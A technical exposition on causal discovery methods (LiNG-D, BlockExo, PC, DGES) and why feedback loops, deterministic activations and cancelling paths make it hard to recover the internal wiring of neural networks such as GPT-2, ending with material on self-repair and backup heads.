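In larger networks, too, the remaining models differ by reversed cycles. Drton, Garrote-López and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Discovery for Linear Non-Gaussian Models with Disjoint Cycles* that two graphs are equivalent exactly when reversing one or more non-overlapping cycles turns one into the other. Reversing a cycle also moves the edges that enter it. If $i \to j$ becomes $j \to i$, any other edge into $j$ now points to $i$.

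Lacerda and colleagues give an example with five variables:

$$x_1 = e_1, \quad x_2 = 1.2x_1 - 0.3x_4 + e_2, \quad x_3 = 2x_2 + e_3, \quad x_4 = -x_3 + e_4, \quad x_5 = 3x_2 + e_5.$$

The cycle $2 \to 3 \to 4 \to 2$ has a weight product of 0.6. In the only alternative graph, the cycle runs the other way with a product of about 1.67, and the edge from unit 1 goes to unit 4 instead of unit 2. Unit 2 still feeds unit 5. LiNG-D found both graphs from 15,000 simulated samples.

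Requiring stability, meaning that the effects of a brief disturbance die away, rules out the alternative. Lacerda and colleagues prove that only one stable model remains if no two cycles share a unit. If cycles overlap, several stable models may remain, because a negative loop can offset a strong positive one.

A stricter assumption also makes the graph identifiable when cycles overlap. If the product of the weights around every cycle is below 1 in absolute value, each alternative graph must contain a reversed cycle with a product above 1, which the assumption excludes. Linear networks meet this condition if their update is a contraction and their units have no self-connections, because every weight is then below 1 in absolute value. Their wiring is therefore identifiable if each unit has independent non-Gaussian noise.

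Self-connections make stability harder to use. Equilibrium data cannot show how strongly a unit's current value affects its next one. Lacerda and colleagues also exclude self-connections with a weight of exactly 1, for which they have no solution. Looped transformers may come close to this case, because the residual stream carries each value forward with a weight of 1 before the layers add anything.

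The number of candidate models is also a difficulty. In a network with every possible connection, any assignment of equations to units may be admissible, which gives up to 3.6 million models for ten units. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes a way to choose among them without assuming stability. Only one assignment fits if every cycle contains a unit with a known outside input that no other unit receives directly. Drton and colleagues avoid the search with a faster algorithm, but it requires skewed noise and cycles that do not overlap.

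Real networks are also nonlinear. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes a result for nonlinear loops of two variables, but that result does not generally extend to larger networks. A linear method may still approximate small variations around an equilibrium reasonably well.

### The condensation

Because the equivalent models can differ in how a loop is wired, some researchers try to recover the condensation instead. This graph merges each strongly connected component into a single node and keeps the edges between components. In the five-variable example it is $\{1\} \to \{2, 3, 4\} \to \{5\}$, whichever way the cycle runs.

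*Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* (Madaleno, Pereira and Markham, 2026) proves that, assuming no hidden common causes, all linear non-Gaussian models that fit the same data have the same condensation. Reversing a cycle doesn't change which units can reach one another, and any edge it moves still enters the same component. The condensation is the most detailed grouping that leaves no loops between groups. Only four of the 52 ways to group the five variables avoid such loops, and the condensation has the most groups of the four.

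Every admissible assignment of equations gives the same condensation, so Madaleno and colleagues' algorithm needs only one, which makes the computation much easier. It runs ICA, picks an admissible assignment, sets small weights to zero and finds the components. Its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of variables.

### BlockExo

BlockExo, which Oh, Han and Park (2026) introduce in *The Statistical Cost of Causal Discovery with Feedback*, finds the condensation without ICA. It works from the inputs towards the outputs, identifying one component at a time. At each stage it considers a candidate block $C$ of variables it has not yet placed, along with a set $P$ of variables it has already placed. It first regresses the variables in $C$ on those in $P$ and keeps the residuals. The pair passes if it meets two conditions:

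- The residuals of $C$ are uncorrelated with every variable already placed, so $P$ accounts for all the influence from earlier components.
- Regressing each remaining variable on $P$ and then on the residuals of $C$ leaves something independent of those residuals, so no remaining variable feeds $C$.

BlockExo accepts the passing pair with the fewest variables in total. $C$ is then a complete component, and $P$ contains exactly the variables that feed it directly.

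Suppose the two-unit loop also feeds a third unit, $x_3 = x_2 + e_3$. The block $\{x_1\}$ fails because regressing $x_2$ on $x_1$ leaves the residual $u$, which is not independent of $x_1$. The blocks $\{x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$ fail for similar reasons. The block $\{x_1, x_2\}$ passes because regressing $x_3$ on both leaves only $e_3$. In the next round, $x_3$ passes with $P = \{x_2\}$ but not with $P = \{x_1\}$, so BlockExo also identifies which unit of the loop feeds $x_3$. But like FCI, it cannot identify which unit of a loop receives an input.

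Unlike the earlier method GroupLiNGAM, BlockExo doesn't need correlation faithfulness, which roughly means that no correlation vanishes because effects cancel. In the earlier three-variable example of cancelling paths, the PC algorithm deletes the edge between $A$ and $C$. With non-Gaussian noise, BlockExo places $A$ first and then $B$. $C$ passes only when $P$ contains both $A$ and $B$, so BlockExo recovers both edges into $C$.

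BlockExo still assumes linear equations, no hidden common causes and independent noise for every unit. Ordinary network activations lack this noise. Like FCI, BlockExo also requires a simple model.

### How many inputs are needed

Oh and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the amount of data that any method needs to recover the condensation of a linear non-Gaussian model. For $p$ variables, with at most $s$ variables in a component and at most $d$ variables feeding any one component from outside, the number of samples must be at least of order

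$$s\log\frac{ep}{s} + d\log\frac{ep}{d},$$

where $e \approx 2.718$ and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The left-hand term is the cost of finding out which variables belong together, and it remains even if there are no edges between components. The right-hand term is the cost of finding each component's outside causes. The bound applies to the hardest models in the class, with $s$ and $d$ no larger than $p/2$.

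The sizes below are illustrative choices for networks with loops:

| Variables | $p$ | $s$ | $d$ | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, small loops | 144 | 12 | 12 | 84 |
| Attention heads, half of them in one loop | 144 | 72 | 12 | 164 |
| Neurons | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 154 |
| Features | 16,000 | 50 | 50 | 677 |

The formula omits a constant factor, so these values are not sample sizes, but they show how slowly the requirement grows. There are 111 times as many features as heads, but the value for features is only eight times the value for heads with small loops.

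In Oh and colleagues' simulations with 50 variables, components of two or three units, and one or two outside causes, BlockExo recovered all 20 test graphs using 384 to 768 samples, depending on the setting. This is about 29 to 39 times the formula's value, which gives a rough idea of the constant. At the same ratio, the 144 heads with small loops would need about 2,400 to 3,200 inputs, few enough to record easily.

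A trained network could need far more. BlockExo's guarantee depends on $\Delta$, which measures how clearly the wrong candidates fail its tests. If $\Delta$ is below 1, the guarantee multiplies the formula by $1/\Delta^2$, so a $\Delta$ of 0.01 makes the requirement 10,000 times larger. Weak loops make $\Delta$ small, because a loop whose weights approach zero produces almost the same data as unconnected units.

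Computation will probably limit BlockExo more than data will. The number of candidates it may have to examine grows exponentially with $s + d$. There are about $10^{17}$ ways to choose 12 heads from 144, without counting the choices of which other heads feed them. Median run times in the simulations were between 8 and 34 seconds, but the components were much smaller.

For larger loops, Madaleno and colleagues' algorithm seems more practical, although it needs more data. With 384 samples in the simplest setting, it recovered 12 of the 20 graphs that BlockExo recovered in full. Its guarantee requires on the order of $p/(\beta^2\sqrt{\delta})$ samples, where $\beta$ is the smallest nonzero weight and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of error. For 144 heads, a smallest weight of 0.1 and a 5% probability of error, this is about 64,000, again ignoring the constant. A researcher can record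 that many inputs, but the smallest weight in a dense network may be far below 0.1.

### A network that forms a single component

Many recurrent networks do not divide into small strongly connected components. In a large random network where each unit receives three connections on average, about 88% of the units belong to a single component. In a looped transformer, every head can influence every other through the residual stream, either on the same loop or on the next one.

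If every unit reaches every other, the condensation is a single node. BlockExo then has to test blocks up to the size of the whole network, and it reports failure if the analyst has set a lower limit. FCI joins every pair of units with an edge that has a circle at each end. For ten units, about $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ wirings are consistent with this output.

For ten units, LiNG-D can still narrow the wiring to at most 3.6 million candidates, or to one if the weights around every cycle have a product below 1. The network must be linear, with independent non-Gaussian noise in every unit. Without those assumptions, the map shows at most how the network connects to its inputs and outputs, and it can identify the units that feed the output only if other units don't.

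## Deterministic activations and failed independence tests

Most discovery methods assume that each variable has some variation that its causes don't determine. Activations in an ordinary forward pass violate this assumption because they are exact functions of the input, so an independence test can indicate that two components are independent even though one directly drives the other.

### Where the variation comes from

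Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, state the usual assumption that every variable has at least one source of variation that enters no other variable's equation. Under this assumption, no recorded variable can be an exact function of the others.

Activations have no source of random noise. Running the same prompt twice produces identical activations, as Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. The rows in a table of recorded activations therefore differ only because the prompts differ. Yin, Wei and colleagues fit linear equations to activations and treat the residuals as linearisation error, not as noise.

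### A chain that loses its last variable

Take the chain $X \to Y \to Z$, where $Y = f(X)$ exactly and $Z = Y + N_Z$ has noise of its own. With perfect tests, the PC algorithm runs as follows:

1. All three pairs are dependent, so it keeps all three edges at first.
2. Given $Y$, only $N_Z$ still varies in $Z$, so $X$ and $Z$ are independent. PC correctly deletes the edge between them.
3. Given $X$, $Y$ is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything. PC therefore deletes the edge between $Y$ and $Z$, which is real.

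The output graph connects $X$ to $Y$ but leaves $Z$ isolated, however strongly $Y$ affects it. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses this chain to argue that determinism always violates faithfulness. Unlike violations caused by cancelling paths, which require weights that happen to balance, this failure occurs for any function $f$ and any amount of noise in $Z$.

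Li and colleagues also found this problem in real data. They took five variables from 3,000 US census records, including annual income and an adjusted income that was annual income multiplied by a constant. PC linked the two incomes to each other but not to age, sex or occupation.

In practice, the result depends on the test. If $f$ is linear, the partial correlation given $X$ is zero divided by zero, and rounding errors determine what the software reports. If $f$ is nonlinear, a linear test does not detect that $X$ fixes $Y$. For example, if $X$ is normal with variance 1, $Y$ is a ReLU of $X$, and $N_Z$ has variance 1, the partial correlation of $Y$ and $Z$ given $X$ is 0.29. A linear test therefore keeps the real edge between $Y$ and $Z$, and PC finds the right skeleton.

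Here the curvature acts as noise, but it depends on $X$, so it can also produce false edges. If $Z$ is instead exactly $Y^2$, the partial correlation of $X$ and $Z$ given $Y$ is −0.35. A linear test then puts a false edge between $X$ and $Z$, although $X$ affects $Z$ only through $Y$.

### Exact sums in the residual stream

In a transformer, some of the exact relations are linear. For any one coordinate of the residual stream, the value after an attention or MLP block is $c = a + b$, where $a$ is the old value and $b$ is the block's output. If $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated with variance 1, the covariance matrix of $a$, $b$ and $c$ is

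$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is 0, so it has no inverse, and there is no precision matrix from which to compute partial correlations. This is true even if $a$ and $b$ are correlated. Rounding may make the computed determinant slightly different from zero, but the computed inverse is then mostly magnified rounding error.

GPT-2 small has many of these relations. It has 12 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. If a researcher records the initial stream, the 24 block outputs and the stream after each addition, all at one position in the text, the table has 37,632 columns. These columns satisfy 18,432 exact equations, so at most 19,200 of them can vary freely. Having fewer prompts than columns also makes the covariance matrix singular, but recording more prompts removes only that cause and leaves the equations in place.

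Suppose a later component $d$ reads the stream, with $d = c + N_d$, where $N_d$ is noise included to keep the example simple. PC correctly finds that $a$ and $b$ are each independent of $d$ given $c$. It then tests $c$ and $d$ given both $a$ and $b$. Because $a$ and $b$ together determine $c$, the test finds independence, and PC deletes the real edge between $c$ and $d$. Limiting conditioning sets to one variable would preserve this edge, but it would also leave false edges wherever PC needs two or more variables to separate a pair.

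Omitting the stream from the table removes these sums, but each block's output is still a deterministic function of the embeddings and all earlier outputs, so it is constant once we condition on all of them.

### A complete layer fixes everything

The state of the residual stream at one layer, across all positions in the text, determines every later activation. Given that state, the activations of any two later components are constant, so they are independent however the components are connected.

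In most transformers, a complete layer also determines everything before it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a decoder-only transformer almost surely gives every prompt a different final state at its last token. The proof requires smooth activation functions such as tanh or GELU, random initial weights, and a finite number of ordinary training steps. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same state. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets the conditions of the proof.

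The final state depends only on the stream at any given layer, so each complete layer also identifies the prompt, which determines every activation in the network. Nikolaou and colleagues recover the exact text from a layer with an algorithm called SIPIT, which tries candidate tokens one position at a time. They note that deliberate choices such as quantisation, which stores numbers at low precision, can make different prompts produce the same state.

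In principle, a single number could be enough to identify the prompt. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, and a randomly weighted sum of a state's coordinates almost surely has a different value for each. If every recorded component also had a different value for each prompt, any one of them would determine all the others, so a perfect test would find any two independent given any third. PC would then delete edges until no component had more than one neighbour, and which pairs remained would depend on the order of the tests.

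Real tests will not reach this extreme, because they assume that similar values of one component go with similar values of another. The function that maps an activation back to its prompt is far too irregular for them to detect. Whether an edge stays in the graph therefore depends partly on how flexible the test is, and a more flexible test can produce a less accurate graph.

### The Markov condition without faithfulness

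If the graph includes the prompt as a variable, a forward pass meets the Markov condition trivially. An activation's parents fix its value, so given them it is independent of its non-descendants. (If the graph omits the prompt, it becomes a hidden common cause.)

Faithfulness fails because each activation is a deterministic function of its parents. Conditioning on the parents fixes the activation's value, which makes it independent even of its descendants, including the components it directly drives. The graph doesn't imply this independence, since d-separation never separates a component from its own child.

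No other graph can account for it either. *Factored space models* (2024) shows this for a variable that is the exact mean of several others, and the argument also applies to the chain. $Z$ is independent of $Y$ given $X$, and of $X$ given $Y$. If an acyclic graph entailed both independences through d-separation, it would also d-separate $Z$ from $X$ and $Y$ together. $Z$ would then be independent of both, which is false.

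Relaxing the faithfulness assumption does not help much. Marx and colleagues list deterministic relations as one way adjacent variables can test as independent. Li and colleagues say that, as far as they know, determinism violates all the relaxed versions of faithfulness. They distinguish these versions from the sparsity rule SMR.

Even the procedure that uses the known order of the layers fails. To find the causes of $d$ in the example above, it tests $d$ against each of $a$, $b$ and $c$ given the other two. Any two of these determine the third, so all three tests return independence and the procedure assigns $d$ no causes. The resulting graph violates the Markov condition, because $d$ does depend on them.

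### D-separation with a capital D

One response is to change the rule for reading independences from a graph. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013, a 1988 paper later posted online) defines an early version called ID-separation. It keeps the rules of d-separation and also treats a path as blocked if the conditioning set functionally determines any variable on it, including its ends. Later work calls the extended rule D-separation. In the chain, $X$ determines $Y$, so conditioning on $X$ blocks the path between $Y$ and $Z$, which matches the independence in the data.

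*A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013) describes a way to check this by redrawing the graph. For each deterministic variable outside the conditioning set, the analyst replaces its outgoing arrows with arrows from its parents. The chain becomes $Y \leftarrow X \to Z$, in which $X$ separates $Y$ from $Z$.

The rule is useful when the analyst knows the graph and which variables are deterministic. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) shows that this knowledge can make an otherwise undetermined effect calculable. In discovery, however, the graph is unknown, and many graphs can have the same D-separations. If $Y = f(X)$, D-separation implies that $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$ in the chain $X \to Y \to Z$, but not in the fork $Y \leftarrow X \to Z$. That difference disappears if $Y$ also determines $X$, as one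 complete layer of a transformer determines another.

D-separation can also miss independences if the analyst considers only how parents determine their children. In the sum $c = a + b$, the parents $a$ and $b$ determine $c$, but $a$ and $c$ also determine $b$. The analyst cannot tell this from the graph alone, because not every function of two variables can be solved for one of them.

*Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026) extends the idea to feedback loops. Its B-separation combines D-separation with σ-separation on a graph with separate nodes for variables and equations. Variables that have to be solved for together form a cluster, and a conditioning set determines all of them if it contains or determines all of the cluster's parents.

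In a deep equilibrium model whose units all belong to one loop, the input determines every settled value, so any two units are B-separated given the input. They are not B-separated if the conditioning set leaves both undetermined. Both results hold however the units are connected inside the loop, so B-separation, like σ-separation, cannot reveal that wiring.

### Finding the deterministic groups

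Another response is to identify the deterministic relations and stop trusting tests that involve them. The analyst sometimes knows these relations in advance. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, combine several datasets and add a variable that labels each dataset. The label determines any property that is constant within a dataset, such as the altitude of a river catchment. They therefore first look for the effects of the recorded properties, then for those of the label, conditioning on the properties already found.

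Li and colleagues' method, DGES, finds the relations from data in three phases:

1. It looks for minimal deterministic clusters, which are the smallest groups in which some variables fix another. To find them, it regresses variables on one another and checks for a residual variance of zero.
2. It runs a modified version of the score-based method GES. When a conditioning set determines either of the two variables under comparison, the method ignores their apparent independence and keeps the edge.
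3. It searches exhaustively for the sparsest graph that fits, but only among the clusters and their neighbours, to remove surplus edges.

The usual score, BIC, includes the logarithm of the residual variance, which tends to minus infinity as the variance approaches zero, so DGES adds a small constant. The *DGES* implementation in causal-learn, a standard software package, uses $10^{-8}$ by default. To save computation, it also skips the third phase unless the user requests it.

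In simulations with one or two clusters, DGES and an exhaustive search generally recovered the edges between clusters and other variables better than ordinary GES did. DGES was much faster than the exhaustive search as the number of variables grew.

Its guarantee requires a noisy variable to have fewer direct causes in any minimal cluster than the cluster's size minus one. The simple chain fails this requirement because the cluster $\{X, Y\}$ has two members, so $Z$ would need to have no causes in it. The chain and the fork $Y \leftarrow X \to Z$ both satisfy the Markov condition with two edges, so a sparsity rule cannot choose between them. The sum meets the requirement because its cluster has three members and $d$ has only one cause in it. The sparsest graph therefore correctly has a single arrow from $c$ to $d$ instead of one each from $a$ and $b$.

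A more basic problem is that none of the variables in a forward pass are noisy. The guarantee covers edges among noisy variables and between them and the clusters, but not edges inside a cluster. Li and colleagues say that DGES may return a fully connected graph for a chain in which every link is exact. This is because real separations in such a network also depend on determinism. If $Z$ is an exact function of $Y$, conditioning on $Y$ separates $X$ from $Z$ because it fixes $Z$. An algorithm that deletes edges based on such independences removes real ones, while an algorithm that ignores these independences keeps false edges.

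Yang and colleagues' method can recover some wiring inside deterministic groups. It assumes linear equations without loops and, typically, non-Gaussian sources of variation. A variable can be an exact function of several others, but each effect must contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks. The sum $c$ meets this condition because it contains the sources of both $a$ and $b$. The condition is likely to fail deeper in a network, because once a component draws on every source in the prompt, the components it affects cannot contain a new one.

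Grouping variables solves only part of the problem. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole vector, such as a map of sea temperatures, as one variable, so exact or nearly exact relations among its entries no longer matter. A researcher could treat each layer's state as a vector in the same way, but every layer determines the next, so the chain of vectors would still be deterministic.

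### Leaving components out

If a researcher records only some of the components, those left out add variation that looks like noise. If few enough are recorded, there may be no component that is an exact function of the others. But this variation is usually not independent across components.

Suppose the prompts supply three independent quantities, $S$, $T$ and $U$, each with variance 1, and the recorded components are

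$$X = S, \qquad Y = X + T, \qquad Z = Y + T + U.$$

$T$ might be the output of an early attention head that the researcher left out. The recorded components form the chain $X \to Y \to Z$, but $X$ and $Z$ have a partial correlation of −0.58 given $Y$. It would be zero if the leftover variation were independent noise. Instead, for a given $Y$, a high $X$ means a low $T$, which also lowers $Z$. PC therefore adds a false edge between $X$ and $Z$, and with more data its test rejects independence more strongly.

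Yang and colleagues describe these shared sources as hidden common causes. Omitting sources would work if each recorded component had its own source that fed no other component directly. The residual stream makes this unlikely. *MechRL* (2026) counts roughly 32,000 connections among the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, so an omitted component will usually feed many recorded ones.

### Injecting noise

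A researcher can also supply the missing noise by adding a separate random number to each recorded component during the forward pass. The noise terms are then independent by design.

The noise has to enter the computation, not just the recordings. Suppose $Y = X$ and $Z = Y + N_Z$, where $X$ and $N_Z$ have variance 1. If the researcher adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the recorded values of $X$ and $Y$, neither recorded value determines the other. But the recorded $Y$ is an imperfect measure of the value that acted on $Z$, so it no longer separates $X$ from $Z$. The partial correlations between $X$ and $Z$ given $Y$ and between $Y$ and $Z$ given $X$ are both 0.27, so PC keeps all three edges.

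If the noise enters $Y$ before $Z$ reads it, $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$, and $Y$ and $Z$ remain dependent given $X$. With injected noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the second partial correlation is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

For $\sigma = 0.1$ this is about 0.1, and a test at the 5% level needs roughly 800 runs to detect it 80% of the time. For $\sigma = 0.01$, the test needs about 78,000 runs. Stronger noise reduces the number of runs needed, but it pushes the activations away from the values the network normally produces, so the graph may describe the network as disturbed by the noise rather than its normal behavior.

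If the researcher injects noise into $a$ and $b$ but not into the stream's state $c$, then $c = a + b$ still holds exactly and the covariance matrix is still singular. The researcher must either add noise to $c$ as well or leave it out of the table.

Injected noise can also be non-Gaussian, as LiNG-D and BlockExo require, but their other assumptions must still hold. In a looped network, each unit's noise must stay the same on every loop so that the network can settle.

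Varying the prompts while injecting noise brings back their shared influence wherever the table omits a component. Holding the prompt fixed avoids this, because all the variation then comes from the injected noise, but the result describes the wiring only near that prompt's activations. If the noise is small, the network is approximately linear there, and the weight of each connection is the derivative of one component with respect to another. A researcher who has the model can calculate these derivatives by backpropagation, without independence tests.

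## Cancelling and redundant paths in trained networks

Injecting noise into every component prevents exact relations between them, but it doesn't guarantee causal faithfulness, because effects along different paths can still cancel.

### Three variables whose effects sum to zero

Suppose that three components follow the equations

$$X_1 = e_1, \qquad X_2 = 0.8X_1 + e_2, \qquad X_3 = 0.4X_1 - 0.5X_2 + e_3,$$

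where the noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Raising $X_1$ by one unit raises $X_3$ by 0.4 directly and lowers it by $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ through $X_2$. The total effect is zero, so $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent.

As in the earlier example of cancelling paths, the PC algorithm deletes a real edge, reverses another and returns $X_1 \to X_2 \leftarrow X_3$. This false graph reproduces the true model's distribution exactly if $X_3$ is independent of $X_1$ with variance 1.25, and $X_2 = 0.8X_1 - 0.4X_3 + u$, where $u$ is independent noise with variance 0.8. The two models differ only in the effects of interventions. Raising $X_2$ by one unit lowers $X_3$ by 0.5 in the true model and has no effect on $X_3$ in the false one.

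Knowing the order of the variables removes the problem, as Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues point out in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012). Here, $X_1$ and $X_3$ have a partial correlation of 0.30 given $X_2$, and a test needs about 90 inputs to detect it 80% of the time. Cancellation is therefore much less of a problem in a single forward pass than in a settled network with loops.

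Triangles can mislead in other ways. Let $a_{ij}$ be the weight from $X_i$ to $X_j$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_3$ if $a_{12} = a_{13}a_{23}$, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ are uncorrelated if $a_{23}(1 + a_{12}^2) = -a_{12}a_{13}$.

### The measure-zero argument

The usual defence of faithfulness is that such coincidences have probability zero. The paths in the example cancel only if $a_{13} = -a_{12}a_{23}$. The weights that satisfy this equation form a surface, which has zero volume in the three-dimensional space of possible weights.

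*Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek, 1995, put online in 2013) extends this argument to all acyclic graphs with discrete variables or linear Gaussian equations. Any independence that the graph does not entail holds only where some polynomial in the parameters equals zero. Because some parameter values violate the independence, the polynomial is not zero everywhere, so its solutions have measure zero. A finite graph has finitely many possible independences, so the union of these solution sets also has measure zero. Parameters drawn from any smooth distribution therefore have zero probability of producing an unfaithful result.

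This theorem mostly does not cover trained networks, which use nonlinear units. Blom and Mooij note that researchers have proved it only for discrete and linear Gaussian models. Meek also wrote that the interesting issues in learning from data concern near violations of faithfulness, which his theorem does not rule out.

### Near-cancellation in finite samples

If the direct effect in the example is 0.456 instead of 0.4, the paths no longer cancel, but the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_3$ is only 0.05. To detect a correlation $r$ with 80% power at the 5% level, a test needs about

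$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2 + 3$$

inputs, or about 3,100 for $r = 0.05$. A partial correlation of the same size needs one more input for each variable in the conditioning set. With 1,000 inputs, the test misses the dependence about two times in three. In fact, it has less than an even chance of detecting any direct effect between about 0.33 and 0.47, so a single unlucky value has become a wide interval.

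More inputs narrow the interval around an estimated total effect but never reduce its width to zero. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026) stress in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* that, at any sample size, a total effect can be too small for the data to distinguish from zero.

Statisticians therefore use a stricter condition called strong faithfulness. Every partial correlation that the graph does not force to zero must exceed some threshold $\lambda$ in absolute value. To test how often this holds, Uhler and colleagues generated 10,000 random acyclic graphs for each setting, with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours per variable, nearly all the models violated the condition at $\lambda = 0.1$, about 90% at 0.01, and about 70% at 0.001. Detecting a correlation of 0.001 takes about 7.8 million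 inputs.

Some of these violations come from weak edges instead of cancellation. Uhler and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with all weights at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This greatly reduced the violations in trees, where only one path connects each pair of variables. It made hardly any difference when a source fed a sink through many parallel intermediates, because strong paths can cancel as easily as weak ones.

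Their formulas give the following minimum shares of weight settings that violate strong faithfulness, for ten variables and weights between −1 and 1:

| Acyclic graph | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| Single ring of edges, without feedback | 37% | 4.5% |
| Eight parallel paths from a source to a sink | Over 99.9% | 64% |

A transformer has many parallel paths because an early head can reach a late one through any of the components between them. Strong faithfulness covers every conditioning set, including many that PC never uses. But when Uhler and colleagues checked only pairs joined by an edge, with conditioning sets no larger than the largest number of neighbours any node has, the share of violations fell only slightly.

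Soares and colleagues propose to assume that the strength of an observed association limits the strength of the causal effect behind it, rather than rely on exact independence. They learn this limit from experiments on similar problems. Their method addresses the effect of one treatment on one outcome, but a researcher could try the same idea on a network by calibrating the limit on known connections.

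### Training is not a random draw

In both Meek's theorem and the simulations, the weights come from a random distribution. In a neural network, training adjusts each weight in response to the others, which can make paths cancel.

Suppose that $X_1$ carries information that should not affect $X_3$, and that training penalises the square of the total effect, $(a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23})^2$. If $a_{12}$, $a_{23}$ and $a_{13}$ start at 0.8, −0.5 and 1.0, gradient descent in small steps brings them to about 0.97, −0.74 and 0.72. The total effect is now close to zero, but all three edges remain, and the indirect path has become stronger. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, would tend to remove the edges, unless the network uses them for something else.

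Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, argue that cancellation is unlikely in randomly generated models but very likely in engineered and evolved systems. For example, one gene may affect another directly while also acting on a third gene that compensates for the change. They show that suitable interventions can recover an edge hidden this way. Their examples come from biology, so they don't show how common such cancellation is in neural networks.

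### Weinberger's defence of faithfulness

Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, defends the faithfulness assumption without claiming that cancellation is rare. He first asks what it means to assign a probability to a weight, since the weights of a given model don't vary. He answers that the weight must depend on some further variable, which belongs in a larger model.

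In one of his examples, a city improves its roads. Drivers then go faster, which would cause more deaths, so the city hires just enough police to offset the increase. Road improvements and deaths become independent even though the improvements affect deaths. But the two paths cancel only because the city based its hiring on how dangerous the roads were. This danger affects both the speed of traffic, through the number of police, and the number of deaths, so it is a common cause that the simple model leaves out.

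Running heats the body but also triggers sweating, which cools it, and the two effects roughly cancel. Animals in which they did not cancel tended to die, so a study of living animals includes mostly those in which they do.

Weinberger argues that these cases are typical. If two weights are coordinated, the causal Markov condition requires either a causal connection between the variables behind them or a selected sample. Standard modelling rules require the analyst to include common causes and avoid selected samples. In the larger model, faithfulness fails only if the paths cancel at every value of the added variables. When a cancellation is pure coincidence, he gives explanatory and predictive reasons to prefer a model that doesn't depend on it.

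This is a good defence of faithfulness as a general principle, and it fits neural networks well because training coordinates the weights. It is less useful when the recordings come from one finished model, because training has already fixed the weights. The analyst could add recordings from earlier checkpoints, when the paths did not yet cancel. In the training example above, $X_1$ and $X_3$ are clearly dependent at the start of training. But the weights differ between checkpoints, so a graph of the pooled data would describe the whole training run and might include edges that no longer exist in the final model.

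### Self-repair

The best evidence of compensation in language models comes from ablation, in which researchers remove or replace a component's output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when earlier parts of a network were ablated during factual recall, later parts made up for the loss. This was surprising because the ability protects a model against damage that never occurs in normal use.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether this also happens with single attention heads and ordinary text. They measured each head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the model's score for the correct next token. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how far the score fell. Self-repair is the direct effect minus this fall. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is replaced and the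 score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3.

This test used up to a million tokens of training text and models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. It focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the score rose after the ablation.

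These results alone do not show that causal faithfulness fails. An ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce, while discovery from recordings uses only runs of the intact network. The results bear on faithfulness only if the opposing paths also operate in those runs.

### Erasure in undamaged runs

Some components counteract others in normal operation. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds $x$ to a token's score and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$, for a net effect of $0.3x$. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$.

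They found such erasure in individual neurons. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the last MLP block and looked at the tokens on which that block compensated most. The neuron that contributed most to the compensation usually lowered the correct token's score before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. In over 40% of the cases examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 compensated for at least 10% of a head's direct effect.

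Different neurons lowered the score on different prompts. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens examined. A graph with one node for the MLP block would combine these neurons with others that raise the score, and the block as a whole nearly always raised it.

Some attention heads also suppress the output of earlier heads. Rushing and Nanda cite work by McDougall and colleagues on these copy suppression heads, which suppress less when researchers ablate the heads they respond to. Since the suppression also happens without ablation, it is another case of opposing paths in normal operation.

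Partial erasure makes an influence harder to detect but doesn't hide it completely. In the three-variable example, a test needs about 55 inputs to detect the direct effect of 0.4 if $X_2$ has no effect on $X_3$. If the path through $X_2$ cancels 70% of the direct effect, the test needs about 620 inputs. With enough data, PC would still keep the edge, but it could miss the edge on prompts where erasure is nearly complete.

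### Backup heads

Backup heads seem to work differently. Wang and colleagues found them in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must name the person who receives something. Heads called name movers normally copy the name to the output. When researchers ablate them, backup heads in later layers copy the name instead.

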